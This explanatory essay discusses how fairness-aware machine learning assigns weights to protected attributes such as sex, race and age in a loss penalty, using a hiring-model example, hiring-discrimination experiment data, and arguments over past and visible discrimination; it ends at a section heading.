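# Weighting protected attributes differently in fairness-aware machine learning

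## What is being weighted: attributes, gaps and penalties

Fairness-aware machine learning studies how to train models whose outcomes or errors do not differ too much between groups of people, such as women and men. One common technique changes the loss, the number that training minimizes. The loss ordinarily measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The designer adds a penalty that grows with the differences between groups, so that training minimizes the two together.

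A designer who considers only one protected attribute decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller difference between groups. If sex, race and age all matter, the designer also decides, for example, how much a difference between women and men should count relative to a difference between older and younger people. Weights are the numbers that express this second decision. The loss contains these weights even if the designer makes them equal or never writes them down.

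The example throughout is an employer that uses a hiring model to give each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The score is the estimated probability that the applicant would do the job well, and applicants who score above a threshold get an interview. The employer's records include each applicant's sex, race and age. Disputes over hiring software can involve several characteristics at once. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit, the proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it made none of the decisions in question.

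### Protected attributes and groups

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The term comes from anti-discrimination law. In *Who is protected from employment discrimination?*, the EEOC (the US federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws) lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information. Many computer scientists write "sensitive attribute" instead. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the widely known software package Fairlearn, avoids "protected" because the package also covers characteristics that no statute mentions, such as whether someone is a native speaker of a language.

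Someone has to decide how each attribute divides people into groups. Sex usually yields two groups in these datasets and race perhaps seven. Age is recorded in years, so the employer has to choose a cutoff, and 40 is the natural one under US law. However, that cutoff hides any difference in treatment between applicants aged 41 and 62.

Removing these attributes from the model's inputs does not remove the problem, because other inputs can stand in for them, as an address can for ethnicity. The employer also needs records of the attributes. As Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, a model need not take sex as an input, but the training data must include it so that the difference between women and men can be computed.

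### Two measures of a gap

A gap is the measured difference in outcomes or error rates between the groups that a protected attribute defines. The simplest gap compares selection rates. Write Ŷ = 1 for an applicant whom the model selects, and A for the attribute, with values 0 and 1 for its two groups:

selection-rate gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 1) |

*The Rules of the City of New York* includes an example, in its section on yearly bias audits of hiring tools, of a tool that selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), a gap of 1 percentage point. For an attribute with more than two groups, Fairlearn calculates the gap as the highest rate minus the lowest. In the city's example, white applicants have the highest rate, 51.7% (412 of 797), and Black applicants have the lowest, 43.6% (170 of 390), so the race gap is 8.1 points.

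Selection rates ignore who was suited to the job. The other common measure looks only at applicants who were. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would do the job well. The true positive rate of a group is the share of its suitable members whom the model selects:

true-positive-rate gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 given A = 1, Y = 1) |

Suppose (these figures are invented) that 600 of the city's 1,390 men and 500 of its 1,181 women would have done well, and that the tool selected 480 of those men and 350 of those women. The true positive rates are 80% and 70%, a gap of 10 points, although the selection rates differ by only 1 point. The tool reached its total for women by also selecting 205 who would have done badly, and it missed 150 who would have done well.

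The size of "the sex gap" depends on the measure, and so does the effect of any weight that multiplies the gap. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses true positive rates because missing a patient whose kidneys will fail is much worse than a false alarm. An employer might choose true positive rates for a similar reason, but they are harder to measure than selection rates because the employer learns how people perform only if it hires them, and supervisors' ratings may be biased.

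### From gap to penalty

Training starts from a prediction loss, often cross-entropy. For an applicant who did well, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over past applicants.

The gaps defined above do not fit this procedure. If a small step raises a woman's score from 0.45 to 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5, she still gets no interview and the gap does not change, so the procedure has no indication that the step was useful. Designers therefore use scores instead of yes-or-no decisions during training, and compare the average score of suitable women with that of suitable men. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), who present *fairret*, a software framework for such penalties, acknowledge that this is an approximation,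 because equal average scores do not guarantee equal selection rates at the threshold. Nakamoto and colleagues train on scores and then judge the trained model by its decisions, which seems the right order.

The fairness penalty is the part of the loss that grows with the gaps, and the fairness strength, λ, is a single number that sets how much the whole penalty counts against accuracy. At λ = 0, the model trains for accuracy alone. In the method of Lee and colleagues, a large enough λ makes predictions nearly identical across groups. This result depends on how the penalty treats the sign of a gap. Nakamoto and colleagues subtract each group's rate from a reference group's and do not take the absolute value in training, so at an extreme setting the model overshoots equality and gives everyone in the reference group a score of 0 and everyone else a score of 1.

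With several attributes the general form is

total loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (wₐ × Gₐ)

where the sum runs over the protected attributes, Gₐ is the gap on attribute a, and wₐ is its attribute weight, the number that sets how much that gap counts within the penalty. Doubling every wₐ has the same effect as doubling λ. For this reason some methods make the weights add up to 1, which leaves λ to set the total and the weights to set the shares.

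Suppose the employer can choose among three models. Model A has the same selection-rate gaps as the city's example, plus an age gap of 6 points added for illustration. Compared with model A, model B has a smaller race gap and model C has a smaller age gap, and both predict slightly less well by the same amount.

| Model | Prediction loss | Sex gap | Race gap | Age gap | Penalty, weights of 1/3 each | Penalty, race 1/2, others 1/4 |
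|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.0503 | 0.0580 |
| B | 0.405 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.060 | 0.0337 | 0.0330 |
| C | 0.405 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.0337 | 0.0455 |

Under equal weights, B and C tie, and both beat A once λ exceeds 0.3, because switching from A to either one lowers the penalty by 0.0167 and raises the prediction loss by 0.005. If race has half the weight, B is the best choice whenever λ is large enough to justify a change from A. The attribute weights therefore determine which gap to reduce once λ is large enough to justify the higher prediction loss.

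### Equal weights and zero weights

The tie between B and C reflects a substantive judgment, because equal weights count one point of race gap the same as one point of age gap. That equivalence may be defensible, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Fair Clustering*, include a separate weight for each attribute in their loss and note that designers typically set it to one divided by the number of attributes. Buyl and colleagues combine sex, ethnicity and religion by "summing" them without explicit weights, which gives each term a weight of 1. *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (2022) criticizes separate penalties for adding settings that the designer must trade off against each other. That is a fair objection on grounds of convenience, but removing the settings doesn't remove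 the trade-off.

"Equal" is also ambiguous. Nakamoto and colleagues compare an average that counts every group equally with one that counts every person equally. The city's example has six race groups besides white applicants, with 1,787 members in total, 41 of whom are Native American or Alaska Native. The gap for those 41 people gets a sixth of the weight in the average if groups count equally, but 2.3% if people do.

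An attribute that does not appear in the penalty has a weight of zero. This is normal in research, since most work on improving fairness deals with one attribute at a time, as Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) observe in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. Lee and colleagues illustrate the result on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. When they penalized only the difference between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants, that difference shrank, but differences between men and women and among finer ethnic groups remained.

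A disparity between finer groups can have zero weight even when the attribute itself has a positive weight. If the employer records race only as white or non-white, the city's figures give a gap of 4.6 points, and the 8.1-point gap between white and Black applicants never enters the loss. Disparities between intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes together, can also go unpenalized. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and the model selects 60% of the younger men and older women but 20% of the other two groups. Every sex and every age group then has a selection rate of 40%. The sex and age gaps are both zero, so the penalty is zero, even though selection rates differ by 40 points between the intersectional groups with the highest and lowest rates.

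Official lists can also lead a designer to give an attribute zero weight. The New York City audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and their intersections, but it need not cover age. An employer who copied that list into a fairness penalty would give no weight to age, the attribute behind the 15,000-person claim against Workday.

### Four numbers called "weight"

Papers in this field use "weight" for at least four different numbers, sometimes within a few pages. One is λ, which Abraham, Deepak P and Sundaram (2019), in *Fairness in Clustering with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, call "the weight for the fairness term" and Jiang and colleagues list as the "fairness weight" among their algorithm's inputs. The main subject here is the attribute weight wₐ, which, unlike λ, sets how much one attribute, such as sex, counts relative to another, such as race.

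A group weight applies to one group instead of a whole attribute. Nakamoto and colleagues penalize gaps for Black, Hispanic non-white and Asian patients, each with its own "penalty weight", which they confusingly write as λ with a subscript. If the race gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, a large attribute weight on race acts directly only on the groups with those two rates, whereas a group weight can help Asian applicants whose rate falls between them. In Nakamoto and colleagues' method, a group's influence does not depend on its weight alone, because the loss multiplies the weight by the group's size as well as its gap.

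A sample weight sets how much one training example counts in the prediction loss, and a designer can use it without a fairness penalty. The best-known method, from Kamiran and Calders, gives each combination of group and outcome a weight equal to the share of the data it would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual share. If an employer had 600 male and 400 female applicants and hired 350 of the men and 150 of the women, it hired half of all applicants, so the expected share of hired women is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Their actual share is 15%, so each gets a weight of 20/15, or 1.33. Hired men get 0.86, rejected men 1.2 and rejected women 0.8. With these weights, the hiring rate is 50% for both sexes.

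One cannot tell from such weights alone which group they will harm. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, applied this method to simulated health data with accurate labels. When the group with more true cases was a minority, its rate of missed cases rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. That increase accounted for roughly three-quarters of the narrowing of the gap between the groups, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

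One kind of weight can turn into another during the computation. Nakamoto and colleagues convert their group weights into sample weights so that standard software can do the training. With the invented figures above, men as the reference group and a group weight of 0.1 for women, their formula gives a suitable woman a sample weight of 1 + 0.1 × 1,181/500, or 1.24, and a suitable man 1 − 0.1 × 1,181/600, or 0.80. An applicant who would not do well keeps a sample weight of 1. Somebody who reads only the training code will see 1.24 and 0.80 and may not guess that they came from a chosen group weight of 0.1.

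### Where the proposal for unequal weights comes from

Abraham and colleagues explicitly suggested giving attributes unequal weights. Their method, FairKM, which they presented at a database conference in 2020, sorts records into clusters of similar items. An employer might use it to sort résumés and then give everyone in a cluster the same shortlisting decision. The gap here is the difference between a group's share of a cluster and its share of the whole dataset. The basic method adds up the gaps on all attributes without prioritizing any attribute.

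Near the end of the technical part of their paper, Abraham and colleagues describe an optional extension that multiplies each attribute's gap by a weight. They give two reasons for using it. An attribute may have a legacy of documented, high discrimination, or discrimination on it may be more visible than on others. They list gender, race and sexual orientation as attributes where discrimination is more visible, and country of origin as one where it is less visible. They state both reasons in a single sentence without arguing for them, and they do not say how large the weights should be or what to do if the two reasons conflict. Their experiments, on US census records and on 161 physics problems, use no unequal attribute weights.

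## Giving more weight because of a record of discrimination

The historical reason that Abraham and colleagues give for unequal weights, a legacy of documented discrimination, is short for an argument with three steps.

1. Past discrimination on an attribute leaves some groups worse off today and leaves biased labels in the training data. (A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether an employee did well.)
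2. A gap that remains on that attribute is therefore a graver wrong than an equal gap on another attribute, or it is likelier to be an artefact of bias.
3. A larger attribute weight is a suitable remedy.

All of this is true only in some settings, and two people who agree that a record of discrimination justifies giving an attribute more weight may still choose quite different weights.

### From past discrimination to a larger weight

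Past discrimination in housing still has effects today. Redlining, the refusal of US lenders to give mortgages in neighborhoods where Black people lived, has been illegal for decades, but *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) traces today's racial inequality in housing both to redlining and to barriers that Black buyers still face. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes how a credit model can raise a lender's total profit and still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because redlining shaped its training data.

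Whether the labels are biased depends on what they record. If they record past decisions, any bias in those decisions passes directly into the model, which *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives as a typical cause of unintentional discrimination by algorithms. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same point about mortgages, where a model trained on old approvals and denials learns the lenders' racial bias along with their criteria. The employer in the running example uses later job performance as its label, so a hiring manager's prejudice affects the labels less directly, although a supervisor's prejudice can still distort the ratings. Past exclusion may also have left a group with less training or experience, in which case the labels are accurate and the injustice happened earlier. The employer cannot tell from the history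 alone which of these situations it is in.

The claim that some gaps are more serious wrongs depends on the idea that disadvantages accumulate. Someone whose family could not buy a house, and who has fewer contacts and smaller savings, loses more from another rejection. That seems right, but it applies to disadvantaged people, and group membership is only a rough indicator of disadvantage. The race gap counts a recent immigrant from Nigeria and a descendant of people enslaved in Georgia in the same way. A 58-year-old whom an employer rejects because of age also loses the same job that either of them would.

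Employers have historically shut women out of professions, and seldom men, but a larger weight on sex does not reflect which group was excluded, at least when it multiplies the absolute size of the gap. It penalizes a model whose selection rate is 10 percentage points lower for men as heavily as one whose rate is 10 points lower for women. Once the gap reaches zero, even a very large weight has no further effect. A designer who wants the model to favor women for a time needs a different method, such as a penalty that keeps the sign of the gap and a target that has women selected at a higher rate than men.

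### Repair, present severity and biased labels

Behind the single word "history" there are at least three arguments, and they lead to different weights.

According to the repair argument, society owes redress to groups it wronged, and models used to allocate jobs and loans should help provide it. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes reparations as compensation for wrongs such as slavery and colonization, together with an acknowledgment of the wrong. Davis, Williams and Yang applied the idea to software in 2021 under the name "algorithmic reparation". According to Tech Policy Press' *Getting beyond minimizing harms of algorithmic systems*, they object that fair machine learning assumes a meritocratic society. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) reports that they justify explicit discrimination in women's favor by pointing to the injustices that left so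 few women in the technology sector. In *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), Davis and Williams argue that redress should replace fairness as the aim of the field. The University of Bristol's blog post *Algorithmic reparation* adds a tactical reason, that algorithms offer a place to start while sweeping claims to reparation may be too ambitious to succeed.

None of this is an argument for a larger attribute weight. A heavier penalty on a gap still aims at equality between groups, which these writers reject as insufficient. Others who share their concern propose changes outside the model. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* recommends changing the decision itself, for example through mortgage forbearance (letting borrowers pause payments) or programs that reduce the harm of evictions, and also building more affordable housing. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy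 Learning* gives a more hopeful account of decision policies. A policymaker who can change how people in each group turn out, and not merely select among them, can sometimes satisfy several fairness definitions that otherwise conflict. But the policymaker has to know the policy's long-term effects on the population, and an employer with one hiring model rarely does.

*Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) comes closest to a rule for setting the weights. It observes that designers have discretion over how much to correct but little guidance. It then borrows from US court cases on public contracts the principle that the correction should match the magnitude of past discrimination. Designers would estimate specific forms of discrimination and calibrate the correction to those estimates. This is workable when the discrimination is limited to a specific setting and period, such as one company's promotions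 over ten years. But designers of attribute weights would need to compare, for example, slavery and segregation with the confinement of disabled people in institutions, and the method doesn't help with this because nobody has a common unit for measuring them.

The argument from present severity avoids that comparison by basing the weight on evidence of how much discrimination or disadvantage a group's members face now. The past explains why a group is badly off, but a group with a terrible history and no remaining disadvantage would get no extra weight. People who see the weight as repair for past wrongs will object that this gives those wrongs too little importance, but the approach at least makes clear what would justify changing the weight.

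The argument from biased labels is about truth more than justice. It holds that the designer should distrust gaps between groups where the records are wrong. Someone with no interest in redress can accept this argument, because correcting for those errors may make the model more accurate. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) mentions that cancer risk models could include demographic variables to adjust for past underdiagnosis in minority groups, which would improve both accuracy and access to screening.

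However, a larger weight can be useless when the labels are biased. In an invented example, 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people include 600 good workers each, but supervisors rated a quarter of the good older workers as poor. The records therefore list 600 good younger workers and 450 good older ones. A model that reproduces the records perfectly selects 60% of the younger people and 45% of the older. It selects every good younger worker but misses 150 of the 600 good older ones, a true-positive-rate gap of 25 points. But the employer can compute the gap only from the ratings, which give a true-positive rate of 100% for both groups, so the measured gap is zero and increasing its weight has no effect.

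The selection-rate gap in this example is 15 points, so putting a weight on it would have some effect. Repairing the labels would be better, either by having someone else rate a sample of the workers or by giving more weight to examples with reliable labels. The most widely acceptable form of the historical argument therefore often supports something other than an attribute weight.

### What hiring experiments measure

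For hiring, the best evidence on present discrimination comes from correspondence experiments. Researchers send fictitious applications to real job advertisements and vary one characteristic at random, usually through a name, a date of birth or a line in the cover letter. They compare the rates of positive responses. If 100 of 1,000 younger applicants and 66 of 1,000 older ones get positive responses, the response ratio is 0.66, or 34% fewer for the older group. Because the characteristic is assigned at random, this difference is its causal effect, which no comparison of real applicants can guarantee.

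In *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* (IZA World of Labor), Lippens, Neyt and Baert report that applicants with disabilities receive 41% fewer positive responses than comparable applicants without disabilities. The gap is 37% for less attractive applicants, 34% for older ones, 30% for those open about a gay, lesbian or bisexual orientation, 29% for racial and ethnic minorities and 23% for Muslims. Employers slightly prefer women overall.

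These averages probably overstate the problem, because small experiments are more likely to be published if they find strong discrimination. *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, 2025) corrects for this, using 3,418 estimates from 283 experimental studies that cover about 1.4 million applications. The correction models how the measured penalty grows as estimates become less precise, then predicts the penalty for a precise estimate. The table shows results for some of the groups.

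| Group | Estimates | Difference in positive responses | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern or North African | 286 | −41% | −37% (−42 to −30) |
| Older | 233 | −38% | −27% (−32 to −22) |
| Asian | 201 | −34% | −27% (−36 to −15) |
| Muslim | 115 | −33% | −23% (−33 to −11) |
| Member of a gay or lesbian organization | 179 | −44% | −22% (−37 to −2) |
| Physical disability | 48 | −33% | −21% (−27 to −13) |
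| Less attractive | 47 | −29% | −18% (−30 to −3) |
| Black | 407 | −25% | −17% (−23 to −10) |
| Mental disorder | 24 | −19% | −15% (−18 to −12) |
| Hispanic | 76 | −14% | −13% (−20 to −5) |
| Women | 543 | +7% | +6% (+3 to +8) |

In the experiments, the penalty for age is larger than the penalty for Black applicants, and women have a small advantage. American history would suggest a different order, with race first because of slavery and legal segregation, sex near the top because women were long excluded from most professions, and age unlikely to come first. The experiments confirm that racial discrimination continues, but they give little support to ranking attributes by past discrimination. Their own ranking is also uncertain, since disability comes first in the earlier summary but in the middle of the corrected table, and many of the intervals overlap.

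Average results for sex discrimination can hide differences between occupations. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) pooled 37 US studies from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 applications, and found no significant gender discrimination overall but important differences between occupations. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) attributes the mixed results of more than 70 experiments in 26 countries to the share of women already in the occupation. The higher that share, the better women applicants do relative to men. IZA World of Labor reports that the overall penalty against women disappeared after 2009, and that women no longer face significant discrimination even in male-dominated occupations.

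Suppose the employer nonetheless took its weights from the corrected table, using the figure for Black applicants for race and setting sex to zero. Age would get a weight of 27/44, or 0.61, and race 0.39. Of the three models compared earlier, the employer would then prefer model C, which has the smaller age gap, to model B, which has the smaller race gap, whereas a weight of one half on race led to B. The employer would also be ignoring sex gaps of any size, which would be reckless in an occupation where managers favor one sex. An average across occupations such as carpentry and nursing is no evidence that this employer's managers favor neither sex.

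The experiments are better used to judge how much of a particular gap is likely to be bias. Say the employer used to invite 20% of its younger applicants and 12% of its older ones. If it discriminated as much as the average employer in Lippens's corrected figures, it would have invited 14.6% of older applicants whose qualifications equalled those of the younger ones. Discrimination would account for 5.4 of the 8 points, and other differences for the rest. If women faced an equal gap, the overall average would give no reason to attribute any of it to discrimination. This is the same inference as in the second step of the historical argument, but it uses present evidence instead of history.

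Researchers give both groups equal résumés, so the experiments don't measure any disadvantage that past exclusion left in people's schooling or careers. Someone who defends extra weight as repair can accept the results and still argue that they omit the main injury. The experiments also mostly cover entry-level jobs advertised online and employers' first responses. IZA World of Labor notes that ethnic discrimination appears almost to triple by the interview stage. Some of the measured penalties are hard to interpret. Employers may know that a disability limits the work in a way the researchers could not foresee, and a line about membership in a gay rights group suggests activism as well as orientation.

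### Whose mistreatment is on record

A weight based on documented discrimination depends on which groups researchers have chosen to study. In *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021) found that 143 of 306 hiring experiments dealt with race or national origin. Their estimate for race is correspondingly precise, at 30% to 37% fewer responses, while their estimate for disability ranges from 10% to 65%. *Disability discrimination in hiring*, a 2025 review by Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, counts 69 experimental studies since 1972. Hardly anyone doubts the severity of past discrimination against Indigenous people, yet Indigenous applicants account for only 17 of the 3,418 estimates that Lippens collected, and the corrected penalty for them is between 5% and 49%.

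The objection is sound against a designer who treats a large number of studies as a sign of severe discrimination. It is weaker against one who separates the size of the estimates from their uncertainty. For a poorly studied attribute, the sensible starting point is the average across attributes, which the designer adjusts as evidence comes in. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) use it in *Different Market, Same Treatment?* to compare discrimination across countries and groups with very uneven numbers of studies. An attribute with few studies then gets a middling weight rather than the low one that a literal reading of "documented high discrimination" would give it.

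The record of discrimination also varies by place, and caste in India is a hard case for any general list of attributes. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, and the state reserves public jobs and university places for the castes that suffered under it, so the history is well known and undisputed. But only 15 of Lippens's estimates come from India, and his list of groups includes no caste. The EEOC's list of protected characteristics also omits caste. Abraham and colleagues, who worked in India and Northern Ireland, tested their clustering method on US census records with columns for race, gender and native country. An employer in Chennai that copied its attributes and weights from the international literature would give caste no weight without having considered it.

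The caste example shows that no single ranking of attributes works everywhere. A designer in India can still make a historical argument from Indian evidence, but a company that uses one model in Chicago and Chennai needs two sets of weights. Smaller differences between places matter too. Older applicants receive about half as many positive responses as younger ones in European experiments, and about two-thirds as many in US experiments. The ranking also changes with the kind of decision. Devos and colleagues compared 2,928 estimates from hiring and rental housing and found that racial discrimination was about 15% stronger in hiring, while discrimination by social origin was about 43% stronger in housing. Landlords bear the risk of unpaid rent, which may be why signs of poverty matter more to them.

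Even an accurate local estimate of discrimination goes out of date. In Lippens's analysis, the response ratio for older applicants falls by about 6.6% for each percentage point that unemployment is above the level that would balance job seekers and vacancies. The figure is 7.1% for racial and ethnic minorities in Western Europe, but he found no systematic pattern for race in North America. A weight that an employer bases on evidence from a boom may therefore be too low in a recession, when more people depend on it.

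### Counting the same fact twice

Many methods, including Abraham and colleagues', square the gaps before adding them up, which makes training push harder to reduce the larger gap. If discrimination has made the race gap 8 points and the age gap 4, training with equal weights pushes twice as hard on the race gap, assuming both gaps are equally easy to change. If a designer then doubles the weight on race on the grounds that racial discrimination is worse, training pushes four times as hard on the race gap as on the age gap. The designer's only evidence that it is worse may have been the 8-point gap, which squaring already emphasizes.

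The strength of this objection depends on the reason for the extra weight. It is strongest when the weight reflects how severe discrimination is now and the designer measures severity by the same gap that the loss penalizes. It is weak when the weight is given because the labels are biased, since that bias can leave the measured gap small or even, as above, at zero. It does not apply when the weight is meant to repair past discrimination, because what is owed has no fixed relation to this year's gap. A designer can check for double counting by asking whether the extra weight would still seem justified if the two attributes had equal gaps. If not, the squared penalty already accounts for the difference.

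### The case for equal weights

Equal weights have advantages beyond convenience, because weights based on a history of discrimination can go wrong in several ways. The historical evidence is uneven, the rankings it supports change with country, occupation and year, and a designer with discretion over the numbers can find a history to justify almost any of them. Equal weights leave less room for lobbying and do not require the designer to claim that one group's suffering matters more. However, an attribute with larger or noisier gaps will still dominate an equally weighted sum.

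The American poet and essayist Audre Lorde rejected such claims in her short 1983 essay "There Is No Hierarchy of Oppressions". Lorde, who was Black, a lesbian and a feminist, argued that people who belong to several such groups cannot fight one form of intolerance and postpone the others, because an attack on any of these groups is an attack on them. Applied to a loss function, her argument counts against any designer who decides whether an older Black woman's age, race or sex most deserves protection.

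It does not quite follow that the weights should be equal. A designer may give age a larger weight because the experiments show more age discrimination in this occupation, without believing that age discrimination is morally worse than other kinds. Equal attribute weights also do little for the people Lorde had in mind, because the sex and age gaps can both be zero while intersectional groups fare very differently, as the earlier example with younger and older men and women showed. Addressing Lorde's concern would mean including intersectional groups in the penalty, which matters more than the choice between weights of 1/3 and 1/2.

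The color-blind view also supports equal weights, but for a different reason, which is that a person's race or sex should not affect how an institution treats them. On this view, favoring a group because of its history repeats the original mistake with different beneficiaries. The applicant who loses a place to a correction did not commit the original wrong, and the applicant who gains it may not have suffered from it. This is a serious objection to repair through hiring decisions. Defenders of repair mainly reply that the present distribution of qualifications is not a neutral starting point.

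Taken strictly, the objection to using people's race and sex rules out every fairness penalty, even one with equal weights, because training with the penalty uses that information. It therefore doesn't count specifically against unequal weights. A more moderate version allows an employer to remove discrimination as long as it applies one standard to everyone. A weight on the absolute gap between groups can meet that condition because it protects men in nursing as well as women in carpentry, although in practice the group that is currently behind will gain. Correcting biased labels meets the condition more easily, because giving good older workers the ratings they earned doesn't favor them. Someone who holds the moderate version can therefore accept unequal weights when there is evidence that one attribute's gap contains more bias than another's, but would reject them when the only reason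 is to make up for past discrimination.

The evidence on this question can divide evenly, as Lippens, Neyt and Baert show in IZA World of Labor. They conclude that broad diversity policies should replace policies for one vulnerable group alone, which sounds like an argument for equal weights. But in the same passage they ask policymakers to put the most disadvantaged groups first. An employer can do both by giving every attribute a substantial minimum weight and adding to it only for discrimination that it can show in its own country, occupation and records.

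## Giving more weight because discrimination is visible

Abraham and colleagues' other reason for weighting attributes unequally is that discrimination is more visible for some than for others. "Visible" can mean at least three things. Other people may be able to see the trait, as they can usually see roughly how old someone is. The public may notice the discrimination through lawsuits, news reports or common experience. Or the data may include the attribute, so that an analyst can compute a gap.

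Abraham and colleagues call discrimination visible when people notice it. They count sexual orientation among the more visible attributes, although nobody can see a stranger's sexual orientation. Visibility in the data would give a different order, since the US census records in their experiments include native country, their example of less visible discrimination, but not sexual orientation. An employer that gives an attribute more weight "because it is visible" therefore has to explain which sense it means, because the argument for extra weight depends on the sense.

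### Traits that other people can see

The best argument for giving visible traits more weight is that they create more occasions for mistreatment. Nearly every teacher, landlord and manager who meets a Black woman can see her race and sex, and any of them may treat her worse. A gay man can often choose whom to tell. Even if each prejudiced person did the same harm to both, she would be harmed more often.

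In the hiring experiments described earlier, the corrected penalties of 17% for Black applicants and 22% for members of gay or lesbian organizations apply only when the employer receives the signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that recruiters can infer the race of 90% of Black applicants but learn the orientation of only 10% of gay applicants. The average penalty would then be about 15% for Black applicants and 2% for gay applicants.

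However, that 2% average comes from a 22% penalty for one gay applicant in ten and no penalty for the rest. Some of the rest avoid the penalty only by leaving relevant experience off their résumés, which makes them look less qualified. And if the employer can measure both gaps, their sizes already reflect the difference in exposure, so a larger weight would count that difference twice.

Which attributes are visible also depends on the setting. In *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), job seekers worry that recruiters infer age from education and work history, and race and gender from names. A recruiter who sees a graduation date of 1985, for example, can estimate the applicant's age without a photograph.

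How visible a trait is to a model depends on how much the other inputs reveal about it, regardless of what a person could see. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, measure this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. The second model's score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tested seven methods of reducing unfairness on 44 datasets, and this score helped to predict how much each method changed the gap in error rates.

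An employer that wants to weight attributes by exposure should use a score like this one. A trait that interviewers cannot see may still be easy to predict from a résumé, and its exposure is then a reason to give it more weight. But a high score shows only that the model could treat the groups differently, so the employer still has to measure whether it does.

### Discrimination that the public notices

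The argument for giving more weight to visible discrimination is that it also damages trust. If newspapers report that a hiring tool rejects women, some women who would have applied will decide not to. An equally large disparity that nobody notices harms only the applicants it excludes.

That is plausible, but an employer cannot know which gaps will stay hidden. If it reduces only the gaps that the public already watches, and a journalist later finds a large one on religion, people may trust it even less for not having looked. Part of the damage is to the employer's reputation, which gives it a reason to act but has little to do with what it owes applicants.

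Publicity is also a poor measure of severity. A group with national organizations and lawyers can draw attention to a gap of 3 points, while a small religious minority may get no attention for a gap of 15 points. Weights that follow publicity would reward lobbying and could also reinforce themselves. Abraham and colleagues describe this pattern in policing, where closer surveillance of an ethnic group leads to more recorded offenses, which then seem to justify the surveillance. Similarly, auditors who look mainly for sex gaps because they are well known will find more of them.

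Bias can be stronger for attributes that researchers study less. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT chose the stereotyped answer 77% of the time for sexual orientation, compared with 57% for race and 39% for religion, two attributes that researchers study more. BERT is outdated and its figures don't measure bias in current models, but they are a reason not to treat attention as a sign of severity.

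Hidden discrimination arguably deserves more weight than visible discrimination. People who notice discrimination can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, which puts pressure on the employer even if the model has no fairness penalty. An applicant whom a model rejects because of a career break usually gets a standard letter and has nothing to contest. If outside pressure will reduce the well-known gaps anyway, the penalty does more good when applied to the hidden ones.

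This argument is better than the one from trust, but the fact that nobody has noticed discrimination on an attribute is no evidence that it exists. A designer who gave the most weight to the least-known attributes might be guarding against discrimination that isn't there. The argument does justify searching for hidden gaps and refusing to lower an attribute's weight merely because the attribute gets little publicity.

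### Attributes that the data include

The argument for favoring attributes recorded in the data is that the evidence on them is firmer. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's check of its own software, which reviews requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. Most of the 7,166 cases included the patient's sex and age, but many omitted race and socioeconomic status. A doctor may see a patient's race but have no reason to record it. The company can estimate gaps between sexes precisely, but its estimates of gaps between races depend on far fewer people. Giving a large weight to a poorly measured gap may make training remove differences that arose by chance.

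However, measuring discrimination more precisely makes the estimate more trustworthy without changing how much the discrimination matters. If designers lower the weight whenever data are scarce, the groups with the poorest data get the least protection. This rule also gives a company that does not want to find a race gap a reason not to ask about race. It is better to collect more data and meanwhile use an intermediate weight, as for attributes with few studies.

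Without data on an attribute, analysts can't measure a gap for a weight to multiply. They sometimes estimate the attribute from other information, such as race from surnames and addresses. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, warn that a weak substitute can make bias look larger or smaller than it is. Some attributes have no obvious substitute. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, recalls reviewers who asked for a name-based analysis of race to be repeated for disability, although names don't suggest whether someone has a disability.

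### Which attributes researchers study

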